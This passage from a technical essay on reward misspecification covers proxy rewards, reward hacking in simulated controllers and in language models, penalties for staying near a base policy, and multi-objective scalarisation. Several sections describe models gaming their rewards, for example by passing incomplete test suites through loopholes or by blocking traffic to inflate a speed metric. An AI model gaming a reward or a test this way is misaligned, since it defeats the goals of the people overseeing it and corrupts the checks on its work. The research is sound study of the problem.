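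| Traffic | Range | Speed near the merge only | Fell abruptly |
| Pandemic | Weight | Penalises health cost too little | No fall |
| Pandemic | Measure | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Weight | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Measure | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Glucose | Measure | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Fell gradually |

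Five of the nine proxies did harm: one of the four with a wrong weight, three of the four with a wrong measure, and the one with a wrong range. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to estimate rates, but the office example suggests why a wrong weight is often harmless. Any charge above 4 units produces the same behaviour as the correct charge of 10, so an error in the weight matters only if it crosses a point where the best action changes.

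The abrupt falls, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, came with a change in the controllers' behaviour. At the merge, controllers with smaller networks let the autonomous car join the highway, slightly slowing the cars behind it. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, a behaviour that *Correlated Proxies* later reproduced. An invented example shows why stopping the car scores better on mean speed. Twenty cars are travelling along a 2.7 km stretch of highway, and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 average 27 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 average 30 metres per second and take 90 seconds, so the mean speed over all 21 cars rises from 27 to 28.6. The mean commute is also shorter at first, because the 20 drivers save 200 seconds between them. That saving is gone once the stopped car's commute reaches 300 seconds, and after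 half an hour the mean commute is 171 seconds. The mean commute keeps growing while the car is stopped, but the mean speed stays at 28.6 because the car only ever counts as one zero in the average.

The pandemic controller did well on everything its proxy measured. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This would be the better policy if political cost had no weight. However, the networks imposed these early restrictions when the public could see few signs of infection, and Pan and colleagues argue that this may provoke unrest.

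The harmless results also need qualifying. In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting was meant to produce a "pacifist run", with the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together, but some controllers found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game went on. When smooth movement was underweighted, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after a period in which the true reward and the proxy rose together. In the traffic task, more precise control of the cars also lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, more testing of the population tended to lower the true reward slightly.

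### Whose objective is the true one

In the glucose experiment, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. In the paper's text, the true objective is the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who is short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that much extra insulin per visit prevented.

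Later studies reverse the roles. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) treats the patient's health as the true reward and a reward that prioritises saving money on insulin as the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does the same. Even the summary table in Pan and colleagues' paper lists minimising health risk as the objective. Whether there is a gap between proxy and true reward depends on which reward someone chooses as the true one, so the simulator cannot settle the question. A reader who agrees with the later studies would remove the glucose case from the list of failures, leaving four harmful proxies out of eight, all four with abrupt falls.

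Other researchers have reused these environments for different purposes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for example, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use human preferences to repair faulty rewards.

### Correlated and still exploited

In most cases, the harmful proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, and the controllers exploited them anyway. Pan and colleagues measured this by correlating proxy and true returns over 30 runs each of two versions of a controller, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. Training lowered the correlation but left it high. Only substituting mean speed for commute time at the merge gave a negative correlation.

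Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same substitution. They measured it over individual situations and actions under a controller that imitates human driving, where fast traffic does go with short commutes. Pan and colleagues measured it over whole runs of controllers trained with reinforcement learning. A proxy's correlation with the true objective depends on the controller's behaviour and can change sign when that behaviour changes.

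This is why a correlation measured before training offers so little protection. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so such cases barely affect a correlation measured in normal traffic. Training then favors whatever behavior raises the proxy, however rare it used to be. In another invented example, traffic flows freely about half the time, when the proxy and the true reward are both 1, and is congested about half the time, when both are −1. One moment in 10,000, a car blocks the ramp, giving a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10. The overall correlation is 0.99, yet a controller that blocks the ramp permanently gets the highest possible proxy return and the lowest possible true return. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but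 stops doing so once outputs move outside the familiar range.

Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a controller does worse than its base policy on the true reward, and they use correlation to decide which rewards count as proxies. A proxy must have a correlation r greater than 0 with the true reward, measured over the situations and actions that occur under some base policy, such as human driving. This excludes absurd candidates such as the exact negative of the true reward, since optimising that also ends badly but nobody would call it hacking. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards may diverge elsewhere. It picks out the cases where the designer would have done better to leave the old controller running, whereas the hackability of Skalse and colleagues applies to nearly every reward.

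### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The same paper derives a remedy. Write σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and χ² for a measure of how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions differ from the base policy's. To compute χ², divide the new frequency of each situation and action by the old one, subtract 1, and average over what the new policy does. Theorem 5.1 states that

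(J_true(new) − J_true(base)) ÷ σ_true ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [(J_proxy(new) − J_proxy(base)) ÷ σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did. The designer cannot see the left-hand side but can estimate and raise the right-hand side. Dropping the constants leaves a training objective equal to the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty.

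In the invented traffic example, λ is about 0.12. Always blocking the ramp multiplies the frequency of a rare event by 10,000, which makes √χ² about 100, so the penalised score is 2 − 12 = −10. Always keeping traffic free-flowing only doubles the frequency of a common event, so it scores 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, against 0 for the base policy. It is also the better choice on the true reward.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually apply KL divergence to the probabilities of actions. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. In the example, it would penalize blocking the ramp about 13 times as much as free-flowing traffic, whereas √χ² penalizes it 100 times as much. Comparing actions can also miss the damage. In the glucose simulator, a controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but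 over a day the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations that the two policies reach. They train a second network to tell which policy a situation came from and use its output to estimate the difference.

The results below are median true rewards over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method, and higher is better. The language-model test used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. In that test, comparing actions is the same as comparing situations. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

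| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

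Every controller ended up far below its base policy without a penalty, but above it with the χ² penalty. In traffic and glucose, the penalty recovered about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic it recovered only about 11%. Political cost probably explains the smaller recovery in the pandemic. Staying near the base policy stops the controller from making that cost much worse, but a proxy with no political term doesn't reward lowering it.

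The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to, and the theorem does not guarantee that any improvement is possible. Liu and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. The best penalty strength in these experiments is the one that scored highest on the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Their method trains the controller against the worst reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, and they choose r by the worst-case return, without using the true reward. This gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier implementation had trained its second network too little, so some controllers still reached situations the base policy had never visited.

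A variant of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. It can show a designer which terms are most open to exploitation, so it is well suited to cases where a weight is wrong. The variant performed worse when the test used the terms of the true reward, some of which had been absent from training, while the performance of the version without that assumption fell only slightly.

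### Spotting a bad controller by comparison

One can also inspect a controller after training instead of restraining it during training. Pan and colleagues collected 74 trained controllers from the traffic and pandemic simulators. One author had labelled 38 of them problematic based on their true reward. A detector compared the other controllers' actions with those of a trusted controller that had a moderate true reward, and rated them by how much they differed. The standard score for such a detector is the probability that it rates a random problematic controller as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so random guessing scores 50%.

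A detector that averaged the difference over a run, using Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions), scored 89% on a wrong weight at the bottleneck and 81% on one at the merge. It scored 53% when mean speed replaced commute time, and 45% on the pandemic. Another detector, which used the range of the differences within a run, scored 88% on the pandemic but 57% on the proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The pandemic controllers may have differed from the trusted one mostly on the few days when they tightened restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days would dilute those differences. All the detectors compared actions, so they share the weakness shown in the insulin example.

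### Whether capability still widens the gap

Pan and colleagues expected from their results that reward hacking would become more pronounced as models grew. Their networks were small (the trusted controller for the mean-speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units), and more recent experiments with language models have produced mixed evidence.

One of them reproduces the 2022 pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems, rewarding them for the share of tests they passed in an incomplete suite. The suite had three known loopholes, such as returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete suite. After the same training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with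 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. During the 14-billion model's training, its pass rate on the complete suite rose to 49% and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Models were given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the judge, a much larger model, rated the 32-billion model's responses worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also compared the response with a reference answer cut that figure to 26.4%. With this reward, the 2-billion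 model's hacking rate was 25.5%, but it rose slightly to 27.7% when the designers added a term for visual evidence, which they measured poorly with a keyword check.

The difference probably depends on how much skill the exploit requires. A model needs some skill to find and write code that fools a test suite, and the smallest model in the programming experiment seldom managed it. Any model can refuse to answer, so when refusal is the exploit, a larger model's main advantage is that it can earn the reward honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports the idea that being able to earn the reward honestly reduces hacking. When the experimenters capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each training step, the two models they tested returned to hacking sooner, especially under lower caps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly reports that hacking rose with task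 difficulty for most of five recent models. *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, found less hacking on a harder set of programming problems, where cheating was also harder. Greater capability makes more exploits available but also makes honest work more rewarding, and which effect is stronger depends on the task.

Software test suites can have the wrong range when they check each feature separately but users combine features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and held back tests that combined them. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the visible and held-back tests was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Giving agents more attempts did not remove the gap, and in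 several settings it made the severe cases worse. The benchmark counts any gap as reward hacking, so an agent that cannot make features work together gets the same score as one that games the tests. Part of the stronger models' advantage may therefore be ordinary competence.

More optimisation can do damage even without further training. If a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, generating more answers optimises the proxy further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases where the true reward rose and then fell as the number of answers increased, and others where it fell from the start. In a few cases it fell or stayed flat, then rose suddenly when the number of answers was high, so a team that stopped at the first decline would have missed the recovery.

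Pan and colleagues also warned that phase transitions come with little notice, but recent work has found some early signs. Beigi and colleagues periodically asked their model whether given solutions were correct, whether a limited test would accept them, and how they exploited the test. A score based on the answers crossed its threshold about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Among versions of the model that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with high scores reached an average of 37% within 20 steps. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the onset before training starts and carries over to different model sizes and learning rates, although it is better at ranking training plans by risk than at reproducing a full run. The programming experiment relied on loopholes that the researchers had planted and on a complete test suite, and a designer with an unknown fault in the reward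 would have neither.

Beigi and colleagues then replaced the faulty reward with the complete test suite partway through training. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's score on the questions hardly moved. When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

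## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot select

Adjusting the weights helps only if some setting gives the desired behaviour the highest score, and sometimes none does. Coverage here means how many of the sensible trade-offs a controller would adopt under some choice of weights.

### Returns with several components

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the terms of an objective separate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard formulation. At each step the environment returns a vector of rewards, one number for each objective, so the return is also a vector. One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Often neither of two policies dominates the other, as when one saves more energy and the other gives better air quality. The Pareto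 front, which earlier described states of the world, here consists of the policies that no other available policy dominates.

Choosing among them takes a scalarisation function, which turns the vector into a single number. The most common is the weighted sum,

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where V₁ to Vₙ are the expected returns on the n objectives and the weights add up to 1. The policies that come out best under at least one choice of weights form the convex coverage set. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, contrasts it with the Pareto coverage set, which contains one policy for every undominated return. A policy whose return appears only in the larger set is a reasonable compromise that no weights will select.

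The weights should all be positive. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two actions that earn (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). If the first objective gets all the weight, the two tie, although the second is worse on the other objective.

### Three ventilation settings

Suppose the office controller now chooses one ventilation setting each morning and keeps it all day. Each day earns two scores out of 10, for energy saved and for air quality:

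- **A**, supply closed: (10, 0)
- **B**, supply fully open: (0, 10)
- **C**, supply half open: (4, 4)

C scores less than half the maximum on each measure because the fan wastes energy pushing air past a half-closed flap. It is still on the Pareto front, since A has worse air and B saves less energy. Many occupants would choose C over both.

Suppose energy has a weight of w and air has a weight of 1 − w. A then scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weights are. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score. On a graph with the energy and air scores as axes, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. If C scored 6 on both energy and air, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

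The weighted sum also makes the controller's behavior change abruptly when the weight changes slightly. The controller keeps the supply fully open at w = 0.49 and closes it at w = 0.51. Dornheim lists such jumps among the practical drawbacks of linear methods. They matter most when the weights change over time. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system whose operator buys pollution credits at a fluctuating market price. If such a system had only extreme options on its convex coverage set, a small change in the price could reverse its entire policy.

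Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) instead measures how far each policy falls short of the best achievable score on each objective, here (10, 10). It multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight and keeps the larger product. The policy with the smallest result is best. With equal weights of 0.5, A is 10 short on air and B is 10 short on energy, so both get 5. C is 6 short on both objectives and gets 3, so C wins.

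| Weight on energy | Weighted sums of A, B, C | Winner | Largest weighted shortfalls of A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3, 7, 4 | B | 7, 3, 4.2 | B |
| 0.49 | 4.9, 5.1, 4 | B | 5.1, 4.9, 3.06 | C |
| 0.51 | 5.1, 4.9, 4 | A | 4.9, 5.1, 3.06 | C |
| 0.70 | 7, 3, 4 | A | 3, 7, 4.2 | A |

C wins for every w between 0.375 and 0.625. More generally, Qiu and colleagues prove that every policy on the Pareto front minimises the Chebyshev score for some positive weights, even if the controller can use only deterministic policies. (They add a tiny constant to the best scores, which doesn't affect the example.) A hard minimum of 4 on air quality would also select C, without any weights.

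### The coin-flip reply

A defender of weighted sums can reply that C was a poor compromise. If the controller tosses a fair coin each morning, closing the supply on heads and opening it fully on tails, its expected return is (5, 5), which beats C on both scores. C is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once the controller may randomise, so it doesn't matter that a weighted sum cannot select it.

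Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result that the set of achievable expected returns is convex when the controller may randomise. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set of returns is convex because each objective's expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts, and the visit counts are the same for every objective. Choosing between two policies with a fair coin toss gives visit counts halfway between theirs, so the vector of returns is also halfway between theirs. A biased coin gives the other points on the line.

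Qiu and colleagues add that, with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every point on its front therefore has the highest weighted sum for some positive weights. This result depends on allowing randomised policies. They give a counterexample with only deterministic policies in which weighted sums miss part of the front.

Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) cite the theorem in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* as their reason for using weighted sums. They train one network that takes the weights as input and produces a complete control policy for a simulated robot. On seven tasks, their method had the best overall performance of the three they compared, with the fewest trained parameters. An earlier method stored more than 1,000 separate policies for a single robot with three objectives.

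But several policies can tie for the highest weighted sum. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two score 5. At any other w, either A or B alone scores highest. The even mixture is therefore optimal only at w = 0.5, where the weighted sum doesn't favor it over A or B. Roijers and colleagues recall a classic theorem that a single additive reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. An algorithm that searches for a deterministic policy will settle on A or B.

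Chebyshev scores break the tie. If the controller uses A on a share p of days, its expected return is (10p, 10(1 − p)), and the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when p equals w, so a designer who wants the supply closed on 70% of days sets w to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and prefer Chebyshev scalarisation partly because its weights give this kind of control.

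### Averages and single runs

The coin flip gives (5, 5) only on average. Each day the office gets either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and fresh air on Wednesday does not help a person who has a headache on Tuesday. If a day is only as good as the worse of its two scores, every day under the coin flip is worth 0, while every day under C is worth 4.

Let **G** be the vector of scores for one run, and let u be the function that measures how good a vector is for people.

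- The scalarised expected return, u(E[**G**]), averages the scores over many runs and then applies u.
- The expected scalarised return, E[u(**G**)], applies u to each run and then averages the results.

With u as the worse of the two scores, they disagree about the coin flip:

| Policy | Average scores | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
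| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The two quantities are always equal for a weighted sum, as Dornheim notes, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them. Any curved u, including the Chebyshev score, requires a choice. At equal weights, the coin flip's average has a Chebyshev score of 2.5, which is better than C's 3. Scoring each day separately gives the coin flip 5, which is worse. Replacing the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation therefore leads the controller to choose C only if it cannot randomise or the designer applies the formula to each run.

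The right choice depends on the period over which people judge the outcome. If they judge each day separately, C is a good compromise. If occupants care only about weekly totals, a controller can use A for four days and B for three, without tossing a coin, and score (40, 30) instead of the (28, 28) it would get from C. Headaches are probably better judged by the day and electricity use over the longer period of a bill, so a single objective may need both periods.

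Most methods optimise averages, and Dornheim describes the scalarised expected return as the usual target in multi-objective optimisation. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object that this target ignores preferences about how outcomes vary, which they consider particularly important in applications such as autonomous driving. They extend Pareto optimality from expected returns to whole distributions of returns.

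Judging each run is harder to program. Most learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a situation is the reward now plus the value of what follows. This addition fails when u is curved. For example, suppose u is the lower of two scores. If one hour earns (3, 0) and the next earns (0, 3), u is 0 for each hour but 3 for the two hours combined. A controller therefore needs a record of what it has already earned to choose the best action. Roijers and colleagues warn that adding this history to the state can make the number of states explode.

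### What trained controllers find

A trained controller can miss a trade-off because a weighted sum cannot select it, because nobody tried the right weights, or because training failed. Researchers often report all three as a single gap.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares three methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie farther away and every step adds a penalty of 1, so the objectives are treasure value and time. This version has ten solutions on its Pareto front, arranged in a concave curve like A, C and B. Two of the methods learn a value for each objective and combine the values, one with a weighted sum and the other with a Chebyshev score. Both were trained with 11 settings of the weights, for 400,000 steps each. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and keeps a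 set of undominated returns for each action. The results are averages over ten trials.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the farthest one. The intermediate solutions that Shah and Jeewa list all lie below the line between those two, so the weighted sum would have missed them even with perfect training.

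The Chebyshev formula can select every solution on the front, so it cannot explain the Chebyshev result. Eleven weights may have been too few to reach all ten solutions. But with the paper's settings and reported returns, an exact optimiser would choose a different intermediate treasure at each of the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With the two extremes, that makes at least five solutions, so training must have lost at least two. Shah and Jeewa observed that both scalarised methods found solutions during training that they later failed to keep.

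Hypervolume, a standard measure in this field, barely reflected the difference. It is the area (or volume, with more objectives) of all the points that the solutions dominate, down to a reference point chosen by the experimenter. The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions but got 97% of the true hypervolume. With a distant reference point, the extreme solutions dominate most of the area on their own. In the office example, A and B together have a hypervolume of 0 when the reference point is (0, 0), and adding C raises it to 16. When the reference point is (−50, −50), A and B already have 3,500, and C raises it to 3,516. In Deep Sea Treasure, the reference point was at −50 on time, while the slowest solution scored about −9.

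The order reversed in a second test, the Four-Room environment. It has three objectives, one for each type of shape that the controller can collect. With 64 settings of the weights, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71 and the Chebyshev method reached 49. The weighted sum also found more solutions, although the paper gives the counts as 14 and 11 in one place and 12 and 9 in another. Since Chebyshev scores can select any solution on the front, the method's lower results must come from the choice of weights or from training. Nobody knows the true front for this task, which was too large for Pareto Q-learning, so how much either method missed is also unknown.

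Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, removed learning from the comparison by giving three methods a complete model of a problem with four states and two actions. They ran each method with 100 settings of the weights. Randomised policies were available, so by Lu and colleagues' theorem every point on the front was optimal for some weights. The weighted sum still returned only the corners, because points between corners tie with the corners themselves, as the mixtures of A and B tied with A and B. CAPQL, a method from Lu and colleagues' paper that adds a bonus for random behaviour, reached points between the corners, but the bonus biased its coverage of the front.

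Kubo and colleagues' own method uses a smoothed Chebyshev score,

−τ log Σ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − Vₖ) ÷ τ),

where Iₖ is a value at least as high as anything achievable on objective k, and τ controls the amount of smoothing. The controller maximises this score, which approaches the ordinary Chebyshev rule as τ shrinks to zero. For finite problems with randomised policies, they prove that each setting of positive weights gives exactly one expected return, that this return is on the Pareto front, and that every return on the front has weights that select it. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights moves the result only a little. This removes the jump between A and B, but because the guarantee concerns expected returns, the method would still choose the coin flip over C.

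The proofs do not cover neural networks, so Kubo and colleagues tested a neural version on eight standard tasks with eight random seeds each. Among six methods, its average rank on hypervolume was 1.75, against 4.25 for the weighted sum. On expected utility across different preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The neural version covered the front better, but the evidence that it would serve users much better is weaker.

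The better formulas also fall well short on harder problems. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 19 problems in which a simulated city divides resources among competing demands. A single controller has to produce a suitable allocation for any weights the user gives it as input. The paper compares four methods on the 16 problems whose true front could be computed, with five seeds each. On the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front, the methods reached between 89% and 100% of the true hypervolume. On the two hardest, which have non-convex fronts and sparse rewards, the best averages were 28% and 30%, both from the paper's own method, which trains with the smoothed Chebyshev score.

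They attribute part of that shortfall to the formula, which works less well when a front is both non-convex and broken into separate pieces. The rewards also make learning difficult. An objective may give no reward until the city produces more than five units of something, so a controller that hedges by producing three uses up resources and gains nothing. On one of the two hardest problems, only 54% of the allocations from Jiang and colleagues' method were not dominated by others it produced. The 28% also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

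A controller can reach a high hypervolume and still give a poor result for the weights a user enters. On one problem with five objectives, a method called Pareto Set Learning reached 99% of the true hypervolume, but 78% of its allocations were dominated by others it produced. Jiang and colleagues also measured whether an objective's score rises when its weight does. On a problem with 100 demands, replacing a plain network with one designed for graphs roughly quadrupled the hypervolume but lowered this ordering score from 0.86 to 0.67, so objectives' scores followed their weights less reliably.

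### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers disagree about whether several rewards are ever necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues quote, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and prefer the more general problem of maximising one cumulative reward. Vamplew and colleagues responded in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accepting that reward matters but contesting the assumption that one number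 is sufficient.

The office example supports Silver and colleagues on one point, because a reward that is a single number can select C. Suppose the designer rewards the controller once, at the end of each day, with the worse of the day's two scores. C receives 4 every day, while A, B and any coin flip between them receive 0, so maximising the reward selects C. The earlier failure was therefore specific to weighted sums. However, the designer has to know that the worse score is what matters, and if the controller acted every hour, the controller would also have to keep track of both totals through the day.

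No scalar reward of this kind can express certain other preferences. Suppose the building can send fresh air to only one of its two wings each day, and the occupants consider a daily coin toss fairer than always favouring the same wing. They rank the toss above both fixed policies. Under any scalar reward for what happens each day, the expected return of the toss is halfway between those of the two fixed policies, so it cannot be higher than both. The scalarised expected return can express the occupants' preference because it applies u after averaging. Roijers and colleagues note more generally that non-linear scalarisation can require a random policy, which a single additive reward never does.

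A defender of scalar reward could answer that the state should record whether a toss took place, so that the reward can include a bonus for fairness. This works only because the designer has already decided how much fairness is worth. If any preference can be expressed as a scalar reward by redefining the state, the reward hypothesis becomes very hard to refute, and so is of little help to the designer.

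The more practical argument is that people cannot always settle the trade-off before training. Roijers and colleagues describe a case where the weights are unknown during training, as with the price of pollution credits. The operator can train a set of policies in advance and pick one when the price becomes known. In another case, nobody can state the weights at all. A new train line would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the members of the committee that must approve it disagree. They could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but people generally find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to set weights for hypothetical ones, so it helps to give the committee a set of finished policies to vote on.

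Roijers and colleagues accept that somebody eventually chooses one policy, and that this choice applies some scalarisation, even if nobody writes it down. Much of their disagreement with Silver and colleagues is therefore about timing. With a single reward, the designer fixes the trade-off before training, whereas a vector of rewards lets the people affected settle it afterwards and change their minds later. Using a vector takes more computation, although sharing one model across preferences reduces the amount. Dornheim cites a study in which a shared model needed less data than separate training when serving more than five preferences. That is a strong reason to keep the rewards separate in an adaptive controller whose users revise their priorities every season.

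### Objectives missing from the list

Even a complete Pareto front covers only the listed objectives. Suppose the occupants also care about noise, which is not listed. A fourth setting, D, runs the fan slowly, scores (3, 3) on energy and air, and makes hardly any noise. C dominates D on the two listed objectives, so a multi-objective method discards D, and the occupants cannot choose it from the finished set even if every one of them would prefer it.

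A Pareto coverage set also needs only one policy for each return. If two policies both score (4, 4) and one rattles the windows all day, the method may keep either. The hypervolume and every other measure computed from the listed scores will be the same whichever it keeps.

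## Situations that training seldom or never presents

A controller can be unprepared even when its objective includes every attribute at the right weight, because it learns only from the situations it encounters in training. Coverage here means the range of those situations and how often each occurs.

### A leak once in eleven years

Suppose the office's boiler leaks carbon monoxide in one hour out of every 100,000, or about once in eleven years. The designer knows this and sets a penalty of 1,000 units for any leak that reaches the rooms. A small extractor fan would prevent that, and the controller decides each hour whether to run it. With the fan off, the average penalty from leaks is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 units an hour. If the penalty for running the fan is 0.02 units an hour, leaving it off gives the highest expected return, even though the objective penalizes a leak heavily.

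Leaving the fan off isn't necessarily a mistake. For a landlord with a thousand such offices, running the fans for 10,000 hours would add 200,000 units to the total charge, while leaving them off would add about 100,000 units from an expected 100 leaks. If 1,000 units is the right charge for a leak, the landlord should leave the fans off. But the people in any one office do not experience the average. If they would insist on the fan, either the objective gives leaks too little weight or they care about something other than the average.

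Now suppose the penalty for running the fan is only 0.005 units an hour, so that running it is optimal. A controller that trains for 10,000 hours has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%, of encountering at least one leak. In about nine training runs out of ten, no leak occurs. The controller is then penalized for running the fan but never sees the benefit, so it learns to leave the fan off. Training would have to last about 300,000 hours to have a 95% chance of including a leak. Even then, a leak that happens while the fan is running brings no penalty, so the controller learns nothing from it.

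An adaptive controller may also forget a leak it has encountered. Suppose it keeps an estimate of the hourly cost of leaving the fan off, and moves that estimate 0.1% of the way towards each new observation. A leak raises the estimate from about 0 to 1, and the controller starts running the fan. It still leaves the fan off occasionally as a test. After about 5,300 of these trials without a leak, the estimate drops below 0.005 and the controller stops running the fan. The same forgetting lets the controller adapt to changes in the weather, so the designer can't simply remove it.

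A simulator can present leaks more often, such as once in 100 hours. The designer must then cut the charge for each leak from 1,000 to 1, or the controller will learn to accept a charge of up to 10 units an hour to run the fan. This works well for known dangers, but somebody has to think of a danger before the simulator can include it.

### Worst cases and tails

An alternative to averaging is to rank policies by their worst outcome. The worst hour with the fan off costs 1,000 units, so a controller with this objective would run the fan whenever that costs less than 1,000 units an hour. It would do so even if leaks came once in a million years, because the ranking ignores probability. Singha (2026) observes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that such methods often lead to overly conservative policies.

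Tail-risk objectives are a compromise. The best-known is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. For example, a fan that costs 0.02 units an hour costs 200 units over a 10,000-hour run. With the fan off, the average cost is 100 units a run, all of it from the 9.5% of runs that include a leak.

| Runs that count | Average cost, fan off | Average cost, fan on | Better choice |
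|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 200 | Off |
| Worst half | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| Worst tenth | 1,000 | 200 | On |

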